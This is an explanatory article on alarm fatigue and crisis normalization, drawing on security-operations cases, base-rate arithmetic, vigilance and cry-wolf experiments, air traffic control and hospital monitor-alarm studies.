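# Alarm fatigue and crisis normalization in organizations facing constant AI-driven threats

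## What are alarm fatigue and crisis normalization?

Alarm fatigue is the weakening of people's response to alarms after they have been exposed to many of them. Much of the research concerns hospital nurses, who hear monitors beep all day, but network security analysts face the same problem. Crisis normalization occurs when an emergency lasts so long that a whole organization comes to treat it as normal, and calling something a crisis no longer changes what anyone does. In both cases, people may miss an event that requires action, especially if it is of a kind they have not seen before.

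A test that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) described in August 2026 shows the problem on a small scale. The agency sent a red team, staff who play the part of attackers, against two organizations at once. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) summarizes what happened at one of them, a government body. Its security operations centre, which monitors computer systems and investigates alerts, was receiving thousands of false alerts, many rated more severe than the ones the red team was setting off. Staff eventually reviewed a real alert, about a system whose owner and purpose they could not identify, and marked it a false positive. By then the red team was reading the centre's email and could see that nobody suspected anything. At the other organization, a water utility, the red team used comparable techniques, and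 staff isolated the affected machines within minutes.

Alarm fatigue may explain the mistake, but the government body had other problems that might have led even someone who had never seen a false alarm to make it. Its several security teams could not see each other's alerts. Its analysts looked after systems they did not fully understand, and they waited on doubtful cases because they had no written procedure for passing them upward.

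The same caution applies to a real intrusion into the Homeland Security Information Network, which the US government was using to support World Cup matches in 2026. DiMolfetta (2026), in *DHS network intrusion was twice ruled a false positive before breach confirmed*, put the first signs of suspicious activity around mid-to-late May. The authorities dismissed the signs twice before confirming the breach. Fatigue is a change over time, so two wrong calls are not enough to show it without evidence of how the same people responded before the false alarms piled up.

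### Six terms that are easy to confuse

An alarm, or alert, is any signal that something may need a person's attention. Researchers have not agreed on a definition of alarm fatigue. *Alarm fatigue in healthcare* (Michels, Gilbert and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 32 publications and found that many defined the term loosely or not at all. It proposes a definition in which repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms leads to sensory overload and emotional strain, and then to a gradual loss of responsiveness. But a nurse could feel the strain and still respond promptly to every alarm, so alarm fatigue is easier to test for if it is defined only by behaviour, as a weaker or slower response to alarms after exposure to many of them.

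Researchers mostly measure alarm fatigue as a feeling. Of the 27 measures that Michels and colleagues catalogued, 16 were questionnaires and six involved observing or timing something directly. *Alarm Fatigue and Missed Nursing Care* (Likos and Tanrıkulu, 2026) used the most common of these questionnaires with 175 nurses in newborn and children's intensive care in Türkiye. The nurses averaged about 15 points out of a possible 36. Those with higher scores tended to give higher ratings to the reasons care went undone on their wards (too few staff, poor communication, missing equipment). The correlations were weak, between 0.21 and 0.27, so fatigue accounted for 4 to 7 per cent of the variation in these ratings. The study did not time responses to alarms. Its result fits equally well with fatigue harming care or with poor staffing both tiring nurses and leaving care undone.

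Two processes can weaken people's response to alarms. In the cry-wolf effect, people respond less because they have learned that the alarms are usually false and expect the next one to be false too. Habituation is the automatic decline in response to a repeated stimulus, whatever it signals. For example, people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains, even though they know the trains are real. One nurse in *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue*, a 2025 interview study, described something close to this when she compared it to human tolerance, with a threshold for alarms that rises over the years.

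In practice, it is hard to tell the two apart by asking people. *A Narrative Review on In-Hospital Alarm Fatigue and Telemetry Monitoring Failure* (2026) distinguishes actively dismissing an alarm from "conditioned inattention", in which a clinician who has met thousands of unimportant alarms assumes, without deciding to, that this one is unimportant too. The review rates conditioned inattention as more dangerous. It is a learned expectation, like the cry-wolf effect, but the person who has it may be as unaware of it as people living by a railway are of the trains.

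Burnout is lasting exhaustion, detachment and loss of effectiveness caused by work. Michels and colleagues list it among the consequences of alarm fatigue, though burnout may also contribute to alarm fatigue. Either can also occur without the other. An accountant can burn out without hearing a single alarm, and a nurse who ignores half of her alarms may be conserving her energy better than a colleague who answers them all.

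Normalization of deviance and crisis normalization happen in groups. In normalization of deviance, a group gradually accepts a departure from its own standards because no disaster has followed. The textbook case is NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Crisis normalization, the most loosely defined of the six terms, means treating an emergency as normal. A hospital that has run on emergency staffing for three years would qualify if the emergency no longer affects anyone's decisions. If the staff were replaced, alarm fatigue would disappear, but the newcomers would learn the relaxed standard or the permanent emergency as the way things work.

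| Term | Whose property it is | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fatigue | A person | The same people answer equally important alarms less often, or more slowly, after heavy exposure |
| Cry-wolf effect | A person | Response drops as the share of false alarms grows, while the number of alarms stays the same |
| Habituation | A person | Response drops with repetition even when every alarm is true |
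| Burnout | A person | Exhaustion and detachment that persist and extend to work with no alarms in it |
| Normalization of deviance | A team | Records in which the group notes a breach of its own standard, accepts it, and later accepts a larger one |
| Crisis normalization | An institution | Declaring an emergency no longer changes staffing, spending or decisions |

### False alarms and true warnings

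Alarm fatigue and normalization of deviance look alike from outside because in both, people see a warning and carry on. In alarm fatigue, most alarms are false or call for no action. Analysts are right to think little of them, but the one alarm that matters looks like all the others. In normalization of deviance, the warnings are true, but the group reinterprets what they mean. For example, engineers measure a part wearing faster than its specification allows, nothing breaks, and at the next review the group decides that this much wear is acceptable.

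An investigator would therefore look for alarm fatigue in logs, which would show alerts that staff closed in seconds, monitors that somebody muted, and response times that lengthened over a shift or a year. Evidence of normalization of deviance would be in signed documents that give reasons, often careful ones, for accepting the deviation. A more accurate alarm would help with alarm fatigue but not with normalization of deviance, since a group that has explained away ten true warnings has no false ones to eliminate.

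Real cases can involve both. A nurse interviewed for *Mechanism, contributing factors, and coping strategies of alarm fatigue* said that when a patient has been on the ward for days and the same alarm keeps sounding, she silences it without checking. Another described a colleague who had her back to a patient when his blood pressure dropped. Someone had silenced the blood-pressure alarm, so the staff caught the problem late. They resuscitated the patient, but he recovered less well than they had hoped. Silencing alarms can begin as one tired person's shortcut. If the ward's rules forbid it but everyone does it for a year without harm, it has become the ward's practice, and a new nurse will pick it up within weeks.

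### Hits, misses and the threshold

An alarm system has four possible outcomes. When danger is present, the alarm either sounds (a hit) or doesn't (a miss). When there is no danger, it either sounds (a false alarm) or doesn't (a correct silence). Two rates summarize how good a detector is. The detection rate is the share of real dangers that set it off, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless events that set it off. Much of the confusion about alarms comes from mistaking the false alarm rate for the share of alarms that are false.

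Most detectors compute some quantity and sound an alarm when it crosses a limit. For example, a heart monitor with an upper limit of 120 beats a minute will sound for a patient in trouble and also for one who has just sat up in bed. Raising the limit to 150 would prevent most of the alarms caused by sitting up, but the monitor would also miss a patient whose trouble shows at 130. Nurses in Taiwan, interviewed for *Coping strategies of intensive care units nurses in alarm management* (Lu, Kuo and colleagues, 2024), adjust these limits themselves. One said that with experience she had learned to set broader limits for some stable patients, but never to set them too broadly for a patient in danger.

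Moving the threshold to reduce false alarms increases missed threats, and vice versa. Axelsson shows this with the extreme settings in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), a paper on software that watches computer systems for break-ins. A detector that flags everything catches every intruder but also accuses every innocent user, while one that never sounds accuses nobody but misses every intruder. Reducing both errors at once requires a better detector, one that has more information or uses it better.

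All of this depends on what counts as a real danger, and people often disagree about that. An alarm can be technically correct but non-actionable, as when a patient's oxygen dips and recovers within seconds. Lu and colleagues cite one study in which 15.3 per cent of intensive care alarms were false, another that put false positives at 43.6 per cent, and an estimate that 85 to 99 per cent need no clinical intervention. The last figure is compatible with the first two because it counts alarms that gave the nurse nothing to do, whereas they count only the machine's errors. Ward staff probably form their habits in response to how often alarms need no action, rather than how often they are false.

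### Why most alarms for rare events are false

When a dangerous event is rare enough, nearly all the alarms from a detector that is 99 per cent accurate are false, though people tend to assume that nearly all are right. The reason is the base rate, which is how often the event occurs among everything the detector checks. When the base rate is low, harmless events outnumber dangerous ones so heavily that even a tiny error rate on the harmless ones produces far more false alarms than correct ones.

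Precision, the share of alarms that are true, follows from Bayes' theorem:

> precision = (base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

The numerator counts true alarms and the denominator counts all alarms, each as a share of all events. For example, a company's computers might log 1,000,000 events a day, of which 10 are attacks. If its detector catches 99 per cent of attacks and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of harmless events, it will raise an average of 9.9 true alarms and about 1,000 false alarms a day. Its precision is then 9.9 ÷ 1,009.9, or about 1 per cent.

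At ten minutes each, checking these alarms takes about 168 working hours a day, or 21 people on eight-hour shifts who do nothing else. A company with five such people can check 240 of the roughly 1,010 alarms. If they pick at random, they will find on average between two and three of the day's ten attacks. The company then catches about 24 per cent of attacks, although its detector flags 99 per cent. The team is too small to check every alarm, even before fatigue sets in. Sorting the queue by severity should help, unless the severity labels are poor. At the government body in the CISA test, many of the false alerts were ranked above the real ones.

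If 99 out of 100 alarms are false, an analyst who closes every alarm unread is right 99% of the time, but she misses every attack. Almost every day confirms her judgment. The cry-wolf effect is hard to argue with because it rests on a correct belief, that any given alarm is probably false.

Axelsson applied this to computer security. He imagined a small installation with 1,000,000 log records a day and two break-ins, each of which leaves traces in ten records. He calculated that even with perfect detection, the false alarm rate would have to be around 1 in 100,000 for two-thirds of the alarms to be true. If the detector raised 100 false alarms a day, precision would be about 2 per cent, and he expected that by then nobody would care when the alarm went off. He concluded that such a system is limited much more by its ability to suppress false alarms than by its ability to spot attacks. The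 same is true of the company above. Replacing its 99 per cent detector with a perfect one would raise precision only from 0.98 to 0.99 per cent, while cutting its false alarm rate a hundredfold, to 1 in 100,000, would raise precision to about 50 per cent.

When Axelsson compared his requirement with published tests of real detectors, several had false alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. The differences among the detectors matter for novel events, meaning events that existing alarms and procedures were not built for. Detectors that look for the signatures of known attacks came closest to his requirement, but their detection rates fell sharply when testers tried attacks the designers had not seen. Anomaly detectors flag whatever is unusual, so in principle they can catch something new, but every one he plotted had a false alarm rate at least ten times too high. His test results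 date from the 1990s and detectors have changed a good deal since, but a detector that flags anything unusual will still flag harmless oddities, which are common.

### What AI does to the arithmetic

AI can raise or lower precision. If it makes attacks cheaper to launch, there will be more of them, which raises the base rate and therefore precision. Suppose attacks on the company triple to 30 a day while nothing else changes. True alarms rise to about 30, false ones stay at 1,000, and precision climbs to about 2.9 per cent. Each alarm is then more likely to be real, but only because the company is attacked more often.

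AI also fills the logs with harmless activity that looks hostile. The Hacker News' *When the Whole Company Adopts AI* (2026), an article built on a security vendor's own data, describes coding agents (AI systems that write and run software for a developer) that open command shells, read stored credentials and set up network tunnels during legitimate work. This looks to a detector like the early stage of a break-in. Alerts triggered by AI tools rose by 685 per cent, nearly eightfold, between February and June 2026. If the company's false alarms grow eightfold while its attacks triple, it will get about 30 true alarms among 8,000 false ones, and precision will fall to about 0.4 per cent.

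| Case | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Precision | Hours of checking a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 168 |
| Attacks triple | 30 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 172 |
| Attacks triple, false alarms grow eightfold | 30 | 8,000 | 0.4% | 1,338 |

Precision rises when attacks grow by a larger factor than false alarms, and falls when they grow by a smaller one. The workload rises either way, and it depends mostly on the number of false alarms because nearly all alarms are false.

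The eightfold case is a stress test, and few security teams face it. AI-related alerts made up only 0.43 per cent of the 16.9 million that The Hacker News counted, so even another eightfold rise in them would add about 3 per cent to the total. Of these roughly 73,000 alerts, 94.1 per cent were noise and 0.02 per cent, or around 15, were real attacks. The vendor classed the remaining 5.8 per cent as genuine risks, such as a coding agent left running with its permission safeguards off. The precision of these alerts is therefore 0.02 per cent if only attacks count as true alarms, and nearly 6 per cent if exposures that no one has yet exploited also count. A team that counts only attacks will learn to treat these alerts as worthless and will ignore the exposures along with the noise.

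This arithmetic leaves out how people react to false alarms, so Axelsson had to make an assumption about it. In 2000 he knew of no experiments on how security staff respond to false alarms. He relied instead on studies of operators in power stations, paper mills and large ships, which suggested to him that most people lose faith in a device well before half its alarms are false. He also repeated old security lore that a burglar should trip the alarm during business hours, when guards are used to it going off for nothing. From this he inferred that if precision was low, security officers would soon learn to ignore every alarm, even on days with few enough to check. This is a reasonable guess, and he left the question of what precision security officers will tolerate for future work.

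## Why do people stop responding to frequent alarms?

Psychologists had been testing ideas like Axelsson's on volunteers since the 1980s, and they found that people learn to ignore unreliable alarms in some conditions but not in others. Distrust is only one of four explanations for why people respond to a smaller share of alarms. They may also get used to a signal they have encountered many times, or lose attention during a long watch for something rare. The share may also fall without any change in the people themselves, because they have more alarms than they have time to check.

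The explanations predict different behavior from a new analyst who takes over part of the queue on a security team that ignores most of its alerts. If the cause is overload, she will fall behind on her first day. If it is distrust, she will check every alert at first, then give up as false alerts accumulate. If it is habituation, she will look less closely after the first few alerts and partly recover overnight. If it is fading attention, she will do worse in the second hour of a shift than in the first, and better after a break.

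### Learned distrust

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz popularized the cry-wolf effect in a 1984 book on false alarms. He told volunteers to expect an electric shock, called it off, and found that the next threat frightened them less. Less fear does not necessarily mean less action, though, and later experiments measured what people did.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave participants alarms of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were true. About 90 per cent of the participants matched their response rate to the expected share of true alarms, so someone whose alarms were true half the time answered roughly half of them. The other 10 per cent answered all or none. Matching works badly when people cannot tell true alarms from false ones. If a quarter of the alarms are true, someone who answers a random quarter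 of them makes the right decision 62.5 per cent of the time (0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.75), while someone who ignores them all is right 75 per cent of the time.

In *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger*, Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) found that people responded promptly when at least 39 per cent of the warnings were true, but much more slowly when only 25 per cent were.

In *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014) tested even less reliable alarms, including some that were wrong nine times out of ten. Across four experiments, 256 students ran the control room of a simulated chemical plant. About six containers a minute went past, and a red light marked those that an automatic system judged faulty. The students had five seconds to send each container back or let it through, while also doing arithmetic to order chemicals.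 The system caught 80 per cent of faulty containers and wrongly flagged 40 per cent of good ones. The researchers varied only how common faulty containers were, so the share of alarms that were right ranged from 10 per cent in one group to 90 per cent in another. They told the students how often the alarm would be right.

In the first experiment, the light was the only information the students had. Of the 35 whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 per cent of the alarms, another 16 answered some and ignored others, and three answered every one.

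The second experiment let 80 other students inspect a container before deciding. An inspection took about eight seconds, stopped all work on the arithmetic, and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when 90 per cent of the alarms were false, the students checked nearly all of them and made the right decision on 98 per cent, and nobody ignored as many as 90 per cent. However, they completed about 61 orders in the arithmetic task, while comparable students in the first experiment completed 75. When a third experiment lengthened the inspection to 14 seconds, the students checked slightly less often, but the results were otherwise similar.

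Knowing that an alarm is probably false does not by itself make people ignore it. In these experiments, people ignored alarms mostly when they had no way to check them. However, the participants were students working for a cash bonus in half-hour sessions, and the inspection never failed, so the results are weak evidence of how an analyst would behave in her third year on the job.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

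An alarm system also affects people while it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler's *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* separates compliance, the tendency to do what an alert calls for, from reliance, the tendency to do nothing when there is no alert. Joachim Meyer's earlier theory implied that false alarms should reduce only compliance, and missed threats only reliance. For example, a guard whose burglar alarm is often set off by a cat has good reason to doubt it when it rings, but no reason to think it would miss a burglary.

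Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, had 32 students keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 trials. One group had no alarm, one had a perfect alarm, and two had alarms that were wrong on 32 trials. One of these faulty alarms sounded when the gauge was safe, and the other stayed silent when it was not.

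| Alarm | True alarms | False alarms | Misses | Average time to report a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 0.82 s |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0.42 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 | 32 | 0 | 1.91 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 0 | 32 | 0.88 s |

In an experiment by Dixon and colleagues, students whose alarm caught every failure but often rang for nothing were slower to respond, and worse at telling failures from normal readings, than students with no alarm. An alarm that missed four in five failures did less harm. Students with the alarm that often rang falsely still reported 93 per cent of the failures it announced, so the cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay, which the researchers attributed to students double-checking the gauge.

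False alarms also made students rely less on the alarm when it was silent. During those periods, they steered worse than students with a perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept glancing at the gauge. Perhaps false alarms do more than misses to convince people that the whole system is unreliable, because a false alarm is obvious at once and a miss may go unnoticed. Manzey and colleagues did not find this effect. In their first experiment, students trusted the green light as long as it was rarely wrong, no matter how often the red light was wrong.

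The question is still open, and the table is a poor guide to where to set a real alarm threshold. Dixon and colleagues tested only about eight students per group, and a failure occurred in every other trial, which gave the students plenty of practice at spotting failures without help. Someone whose plant fails once in five years has no such practice, so if the alarm misses the failure, she has little else to help her notice it.

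### When ignoring an alarm is the sensible choice

Suppose that 5 per cent of a company's alarms are true, and that an analyst can find out which by spending ten minutes on each. Let p be the share of alarms that are true, C the cost of a check, and L the loss that a check prevents when the alarm is real. Checking costs C every time. Ignoring costs L, but only in the fraction p of cases, so its average cost is p × L. Ignoring is cheaper when

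> p × L < C, which is the same as L < C ÷ p

If 5% of alarms are real, ignoring an alarm makes sense only if missing a real one costs less than 20 times as much as a check. When an analyst's time costs $60 an hour, a ten-minute check costs $10, so the limit is $200. If a missed break-in costs $500,000, ignoring an alarm costs $25,000 on average, or 2,500 times the cost of checking it.

The employer bears the $500,000 loss, while the analyst loses her own time and may face trouble later if someone traces the miss to her. If that trouble takes an average of 150 minutes per miss, counting the many misses that are never traced back, then ignoring an alarm takes 7.5 minutes of her time on average and checking it takes ten. Ignoring 100 alarms saves her 1,000 minutes of checking and leads to an expected 750 minutes of trouble, so she saves 250 minutes overall. Her employer saves $1,000 of labour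 but loses an average of $2.5 million.

When each alarm is 95 per cent likely to be false, a person can stop responding without being lazy or cynical. But after she closes 20 alarms unread, the chance that at least one was real is 64 per cent, and after 100 it is over 99 per cent.

Someone who cannot check an alarm must either act on it or ignore it. At 5 per cent precision, acting is worthwhile only if a miss does more than 19 times as much harm as a needless response. In Manzey and colleagues' experiment, students earned two points for a right decision and lost two for either kind of wrong one, so ignoring alarms was the better strategy whenever fewer than half were true. Manzey and colleagues call this rational but unsafe. Where a miss could be catastrophic and nobody can check, they recommend requiring people to respond to every alarm, as airline pilots must when their collision-avoidance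 system tells them to climb or descend. This takes the decision away from people whose own incentives favour the unsafe choice.

People also do not always act to maximize their points. When the students Manzey tested could check alarms, they checked those that were 90 per cent likely to be false far more often than those that were 90 per cent likely to be true, although both carried the same risk of error and the same penalty. They seemed to feel that missing a real fault was worse than reworking a good container. This tendency protects against the cry-wolf effect as long as people have time to check.

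### Habituation

People can stop noticing a warning even when they trust it completely. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues recorded a large drop in activity in the brain's visual areas on only the second exposure to a security warning (*How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*).

In *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018) followed this process over a working week. Each day, they scanned the brains of 15 people and tracked their eyes while showing them 260 images, most of them computer security warnings. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The other half were "polymorphic", meaning that they changed in appearance each time they were shown, with a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle or a zoom. The researchers also included pictures that the participants had never seen, to distinguish the effect of repetition from ordinary tiredness.

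Activity in the visual areas of the brain fell as the warnings repeated. People's eyes came to rest on an image about nine times on the first day and about seven times on the fifth. The brain's response partly recovered overnight, but by the fifth day the scans no longer showed a significant recovery. The response fell less for warnings whose appearance changed.

Brain activity is only indirect evidence of behaviour, so Vance and colleagues ran a second experiment outside the laboratory. They built an app store and asked students to install and rate three apps every weekday for three weeks on their own phones. Before each installation, a warning listed what the app wanted to do. Participants were told to refuse any app that asked to do one of four things, such as charging purchases to their credit card or deleting their photos, and they had passed a quiz on the list. The 102 people who stayed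 in the study saw fewer than five warnings a day on average. The share of forbidden apps refused fell from 87 to 55 per cent among those whose warning always looked the same, and from 87 to 76 per cent among those whose warning kept changing.

That decline could also reflect the cry-wolf effect, with participants learning that the warnings didn't matter. Only about a third of the warnings listed a forbidden permission, and the apps were safe, so nobody suffered for ignoring a warning. But both groups had the same chance to learn that, and the only planned difference between them was the look of the warning, so the 21-point gap at the end is good evidence of habituation. The 11-point fall among people who saw changing warnings could have come from distrust, boredom or habituation to the variations themselves.

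Habituation is especially dangerous when something new happens, because the new message usually appears in the same kind of box as earlier ones. Vance and colleagues cite a 2013 online experiment in which Bravo-Lillo and colleagues showed people the same dialog box many times in quick succession, then changed its contents. Only 14 per cent noticed the change immediately.

### Failing attention

Alarms exist partly because people are bad at watching for rare events. During the Second World War, British airmen searching their radar screens for German submarines on long flights over the Bay of Biscay missed more of them as the hours passed, despite thorough training and an obvious motive to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to investigate. He had volunteers watch a clock-like dial whose pointer moved in regular steps and report the occasional double step. According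 to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10 per cent within half an hour and more gradually over the rest of the two-hour session.

Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (2025), a review of about 75 years of research, reports Mackworth's finding that a telephone call in the middle of the watch, a half-hour break, or feedback on performance could reduce or remove it. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect.

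Researchers still disagree about why people report fewer signals over time. An observer may raise her threshold and report only the clearest signals, become worse at telling signals from noise, or stop looking for a few seconds at a time. McCarley and Yamani found evidence of all three in 2021, but when other researchers applied the same method to a larger set of data, they found lapses in attention instead of worsening discrimination. Learned expectations also play a part. In 1978 Craig analysed 30 published studies and concluded that people begin a watch by overestimating how often signals will come, and report fewer as they learn the actual rate. This closely resembles the matching that Bliss and colleagues saw with alarms, so some of what looks like flagging attention may be people correctly learning that signals are rare.

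People miss more targets when targets are rare, even if they haven't been watching for long. In a 2005 experiment, Wolfe and colleagues had people search artificial baggage for a target item. When they cut the share of bags containing a target from 50 per cent to 1 per cent, the share of targets people missed rose fourfold, as *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports. People usually also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, interprets this pattern as a sign that people demand stronger evidence before they say a target is present, and give up the search sooner. In some experiments, a number of the misses happen because people are so used to answering "nothing there" that they press the button too fast.

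Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, studied much rarer targets, using millions of searches in a game. According to a summary from the Association for Psychological Science, *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players had 78 illegal items to look for, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time. They found only 27 per cent of these, compared with 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time. The players had little to lose by missing an item, but trained radiologists and airport screeners also miss more when targets are rare. A new kind of event is rarer than anything in the game, and it is not on the list of things people are looking for.

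Someone checking an alert does the same kind of search, looking through records for signs of an attack and nearly always finding none. The experiments of Manzey and colleagues differ most from real work in that a check always gave the right answer. If an analyst recognizes only half of the real attacks she examines, each check is worth half as much. When 5 per cent of alarms are real, ignoring them is then the better choice if preventing a miss is worth less than the effort of 40 checks, rather than 20. An investigator who finds that somebody opened the crucial alert and closed it as a false positive cannot assume that distrust was the reason, because the analyst may have looked and failed to recognize the attack.

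### Too many alarms for the time available

The five analysts in the earlier example could each check 48 alarms a day, which together covered 240 of the company's roughly 1,010. If one analyst's share grows from 48 alarms to 480, her response rate falls from 100 to 10 per cent, even though her trust, eyesight and diligence are unchanged.

Overload can look like alarm fatigue, but counting the alerts an analyst checks properly can separate the two. If the number stays near 48 while the share of alerts she checks falls, the problem is overload. If the number drops to 30 and then to 20, the way she responds to alerts has changed as well.

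The fourth experiment of Manzey and colleagues shows that a heavier workload can make people distrust alarms again. They gave 60 new students the same alarms and the same eight-second inspection as in the second experiment, and added a third job, opening and closing valves in a set order to change the plant's coolant. Where only 10 per cent of alarms were true, the group ignored most of them, and three of the 12 students ignored more than 90 per cent, which no student in the second experiment had done. Where 30 or 50 per cent were true, checking was still the most common response, so the busy students saved time on the alarms least likely to be true.

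When 70 per cent of the alarms were true, people also saved time by now responding to most of them immediately. Time pressure therefore made people dismiss unreliable alarms and obey fairly reliable ones, in both cases without checking them. However, Manzey and colleagues increased the workload by adding another task, not more alarms, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about how people respond when there are too many alarms.

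### Air traffic controllers who kept responding

Frequent false alarms do not always make people less responsive. Air traffic controllers' computers sound a conflict alert when two aircraft seem about to pass closer together than the rules allow. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) used radar records of 497 alerts from five US facilities to work out which were true and whether, and how quickly, the aircraft changed course. They found that 47 per cent were false, but controllers at facilities with more false alerts were no more likely to miss a true one, no slower to respond, and no more likely to let aircraft get too close. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert sounded.

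This is strong evidence that a high rate of false alarms is not enough on its own to cause a cry-wolf effect, because it comes from professionals handling real aircraft. It also fits the laboratory results. Controllers can check an alert at a glance against the radar picture, as Manzey's students could check theirs, and 53 per cent of the controllers' alerts were true, well above the 39 per cent at which Getty and colleagues still saw prompt responses. Many security teams have a lower share of true alerts. However, five facilities are few for a comparison, and we can't tell from a controller who had already turned the aircraft how she would respond to an alert that surprised her.

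Other air traffic alarms are much less precise. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62 per cent of conflict alerts for aircraft flying between airports were nuisances, as were 91 per cent of warnings that an aircraft was flying too low. The estimate relies partly on which alerts controllers responded to, so it could misclassify a real warning as a nuisance if a tired controller ignored it. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that expert reviewers judged 313 of 315 conflict alerts in West African airspace over 11 months to be false. A cry-wolf effect is most likely where false alerts are this common, but it is almost impossible to measure there because controllers had only two true alerts to respond to.

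### Matching the remedy to the cause

Each explanation suggests a different remedy, and each remedy addresses only one cause. For example, Vance's changing warnings would not help an analyst who has 480 alerts and time to review only 48.

| Explanation | Pattern that points to it | Remedy it implies | Main limit of the remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned distrust | Response falls as the share of false alarms rises, most of all where people cannot check | Fewer false alarms, and a quick way to check each one | When real events are very rare, even a good detector is mostly wrong |
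| Habituation | Response falls as the same warning repeats, even if it is true, and partly recovers after a rest | Show the warning less often and vary how it looks | People still refused fewer forbidden apps after three weeks of varied warnings |
| Failing attention | Performance drops within a shift, and people miss rare events even when they look | Shorter watches, breaks, feedback, and bursts of practice cases | In *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the account of seven attempted fixes lists only practice bursts as improving detection, and they also raised false alarms |
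| Overload | The number of alarms checked holds steady while the share falls | More staff, fewer alarms, or better sorting of the queue | Extra time does not help people who no longer believe the alarms or no longer see them |

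## What have hospitals learned about alarm fatigue?

Hospitals probably have the longest record of alarm fatigue of any workplace. *AF among Nurses Working in Neonatal and Paediatric Intensive Care Units* (Ali and Alharbi, 2024) dates the first report to 1974, when ECRI, a US non-profit that assesses medical technology, described a patient who was burned after a nurse ignored the alarm on a hypothermia machine. Intensive care has become much noisier since then. A bedside monitor has alarm limits for heart rhythm, blood pressure, breathing and blood oxygen, and ventilators and infusion pumps have their own alarms. The limits are sensitive because a missed cardiac arrest can kill, while a false alarm only means a short walk for a nurse, although she often has two or more patients to check.

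Alarm fatigue became a national issue in the United States after a patient died at a prestigious medical centre in 2010. The monitor had sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators took this as a sign of alarm fatigue and concluded that it had contributed to the death (Drew, Harris and colleagues, *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices*, 2014). However, they were relying on what staff remembered, and a nurse busy with another patient might not remember an alarm either.

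The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, issued an alert about alarm safety in 2013. It named alarm fatigue as the most common contributing factor in alarm-related sentinel events, its term for incidents that kill or seriously harm a patient. In 2014 it made alarm safety one of its National Patient Safety Goals. Its *National Performance Goals* (2025), which replaced that set and took effect in January 2026, still require hospitals to improve the safety of their clinical alarm systems.

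Alarms can fail to protect patients for reasons other than fatigue. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund et al., 2026) describes a patient who died after an operation because staff had turned the alarms off and never turned them back on. The staff may have been tired of the noise, or they may have forgotten.

### How many alarms, and how many are false?

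Drew and her colleagues recorded all 2,558,760 monitor alarms from the 461 patients in five adult intensive care units in San Francisco in March 2013. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, or 187 a day for each occupied bed. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear an alarm about every four minutes.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 alarms for six heart-rhythm problems, using all the recorded heart traces and, when needed, blood pressure and oxygen readings. They judged 88.8 per cent of the alarms false. One patient, whose heart gave a weak signal in most of the traces, set off 45 per cent of the alarms. Even if all of those were false, about 80 per cent of the other patients' alarms were false too. About a third of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation, a chaotic rhythm that stops the heart from pumping, were false, compared with 97 per cent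 of those for ventricular bradycardia, an abnormally slow rhythm.

Even true alarms seldom called for treatment. The monitors raised 3,861 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that starts in the heart's lower chambers, and 502 were true. An implanted device in one patient had ended 334 of these episodes by itself. Of the other 168, only 12 lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Those 12 were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

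Some of the alarms were easy to prevent. One patient had a persistent irregular heartbeat that averaged 130 to 135 beats a minute, and the monitor's upper limit was 130. The nurse did not raise the limit, and the monitor produced 211 alarms an hour for six days. Drew and colleagues suggest that a limit of 150 would have been reasonable.

More recent counts are also high, although they are hard to compare. *Exploring alarm fatigue among clinical nurses through a human factors engineering framework* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites about 820 alarms a day for each adult intensive care patient, and as many as 1,503. The San Francisco figure of 187 rises to about 1,250 if silent messages count, so the newer figures don't necessarily show an increase. Outside intensive care, *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019) gives up to 152 a day for each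 child. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* reports 565,413 alarms from blood-oxygen and pulse monitors in a newborn unit in Kenya. Of these, 87 per cent lasted 30 seconds or less, so most were over before a nurse could have done much about them.

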